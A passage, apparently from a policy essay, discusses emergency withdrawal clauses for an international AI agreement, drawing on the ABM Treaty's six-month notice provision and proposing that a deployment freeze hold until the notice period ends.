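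A government will also want a way out in an emergency. The ABM Treaty allowed a party to withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. A legal exit makes cheating less attractive, since a government that badly wants to leave can do so openly. It also gives the rival more time to prepare than the two days' warning Washington had in 1961. With AI, six months is close to the whole American lead on some estimates, so a government that felt threatened might not wait that long. A shorter notice period might be easier to keep. The agreement should state that the freeze applies until the notice period ends, so that deploying a forbidden model before then is plainly a breach.
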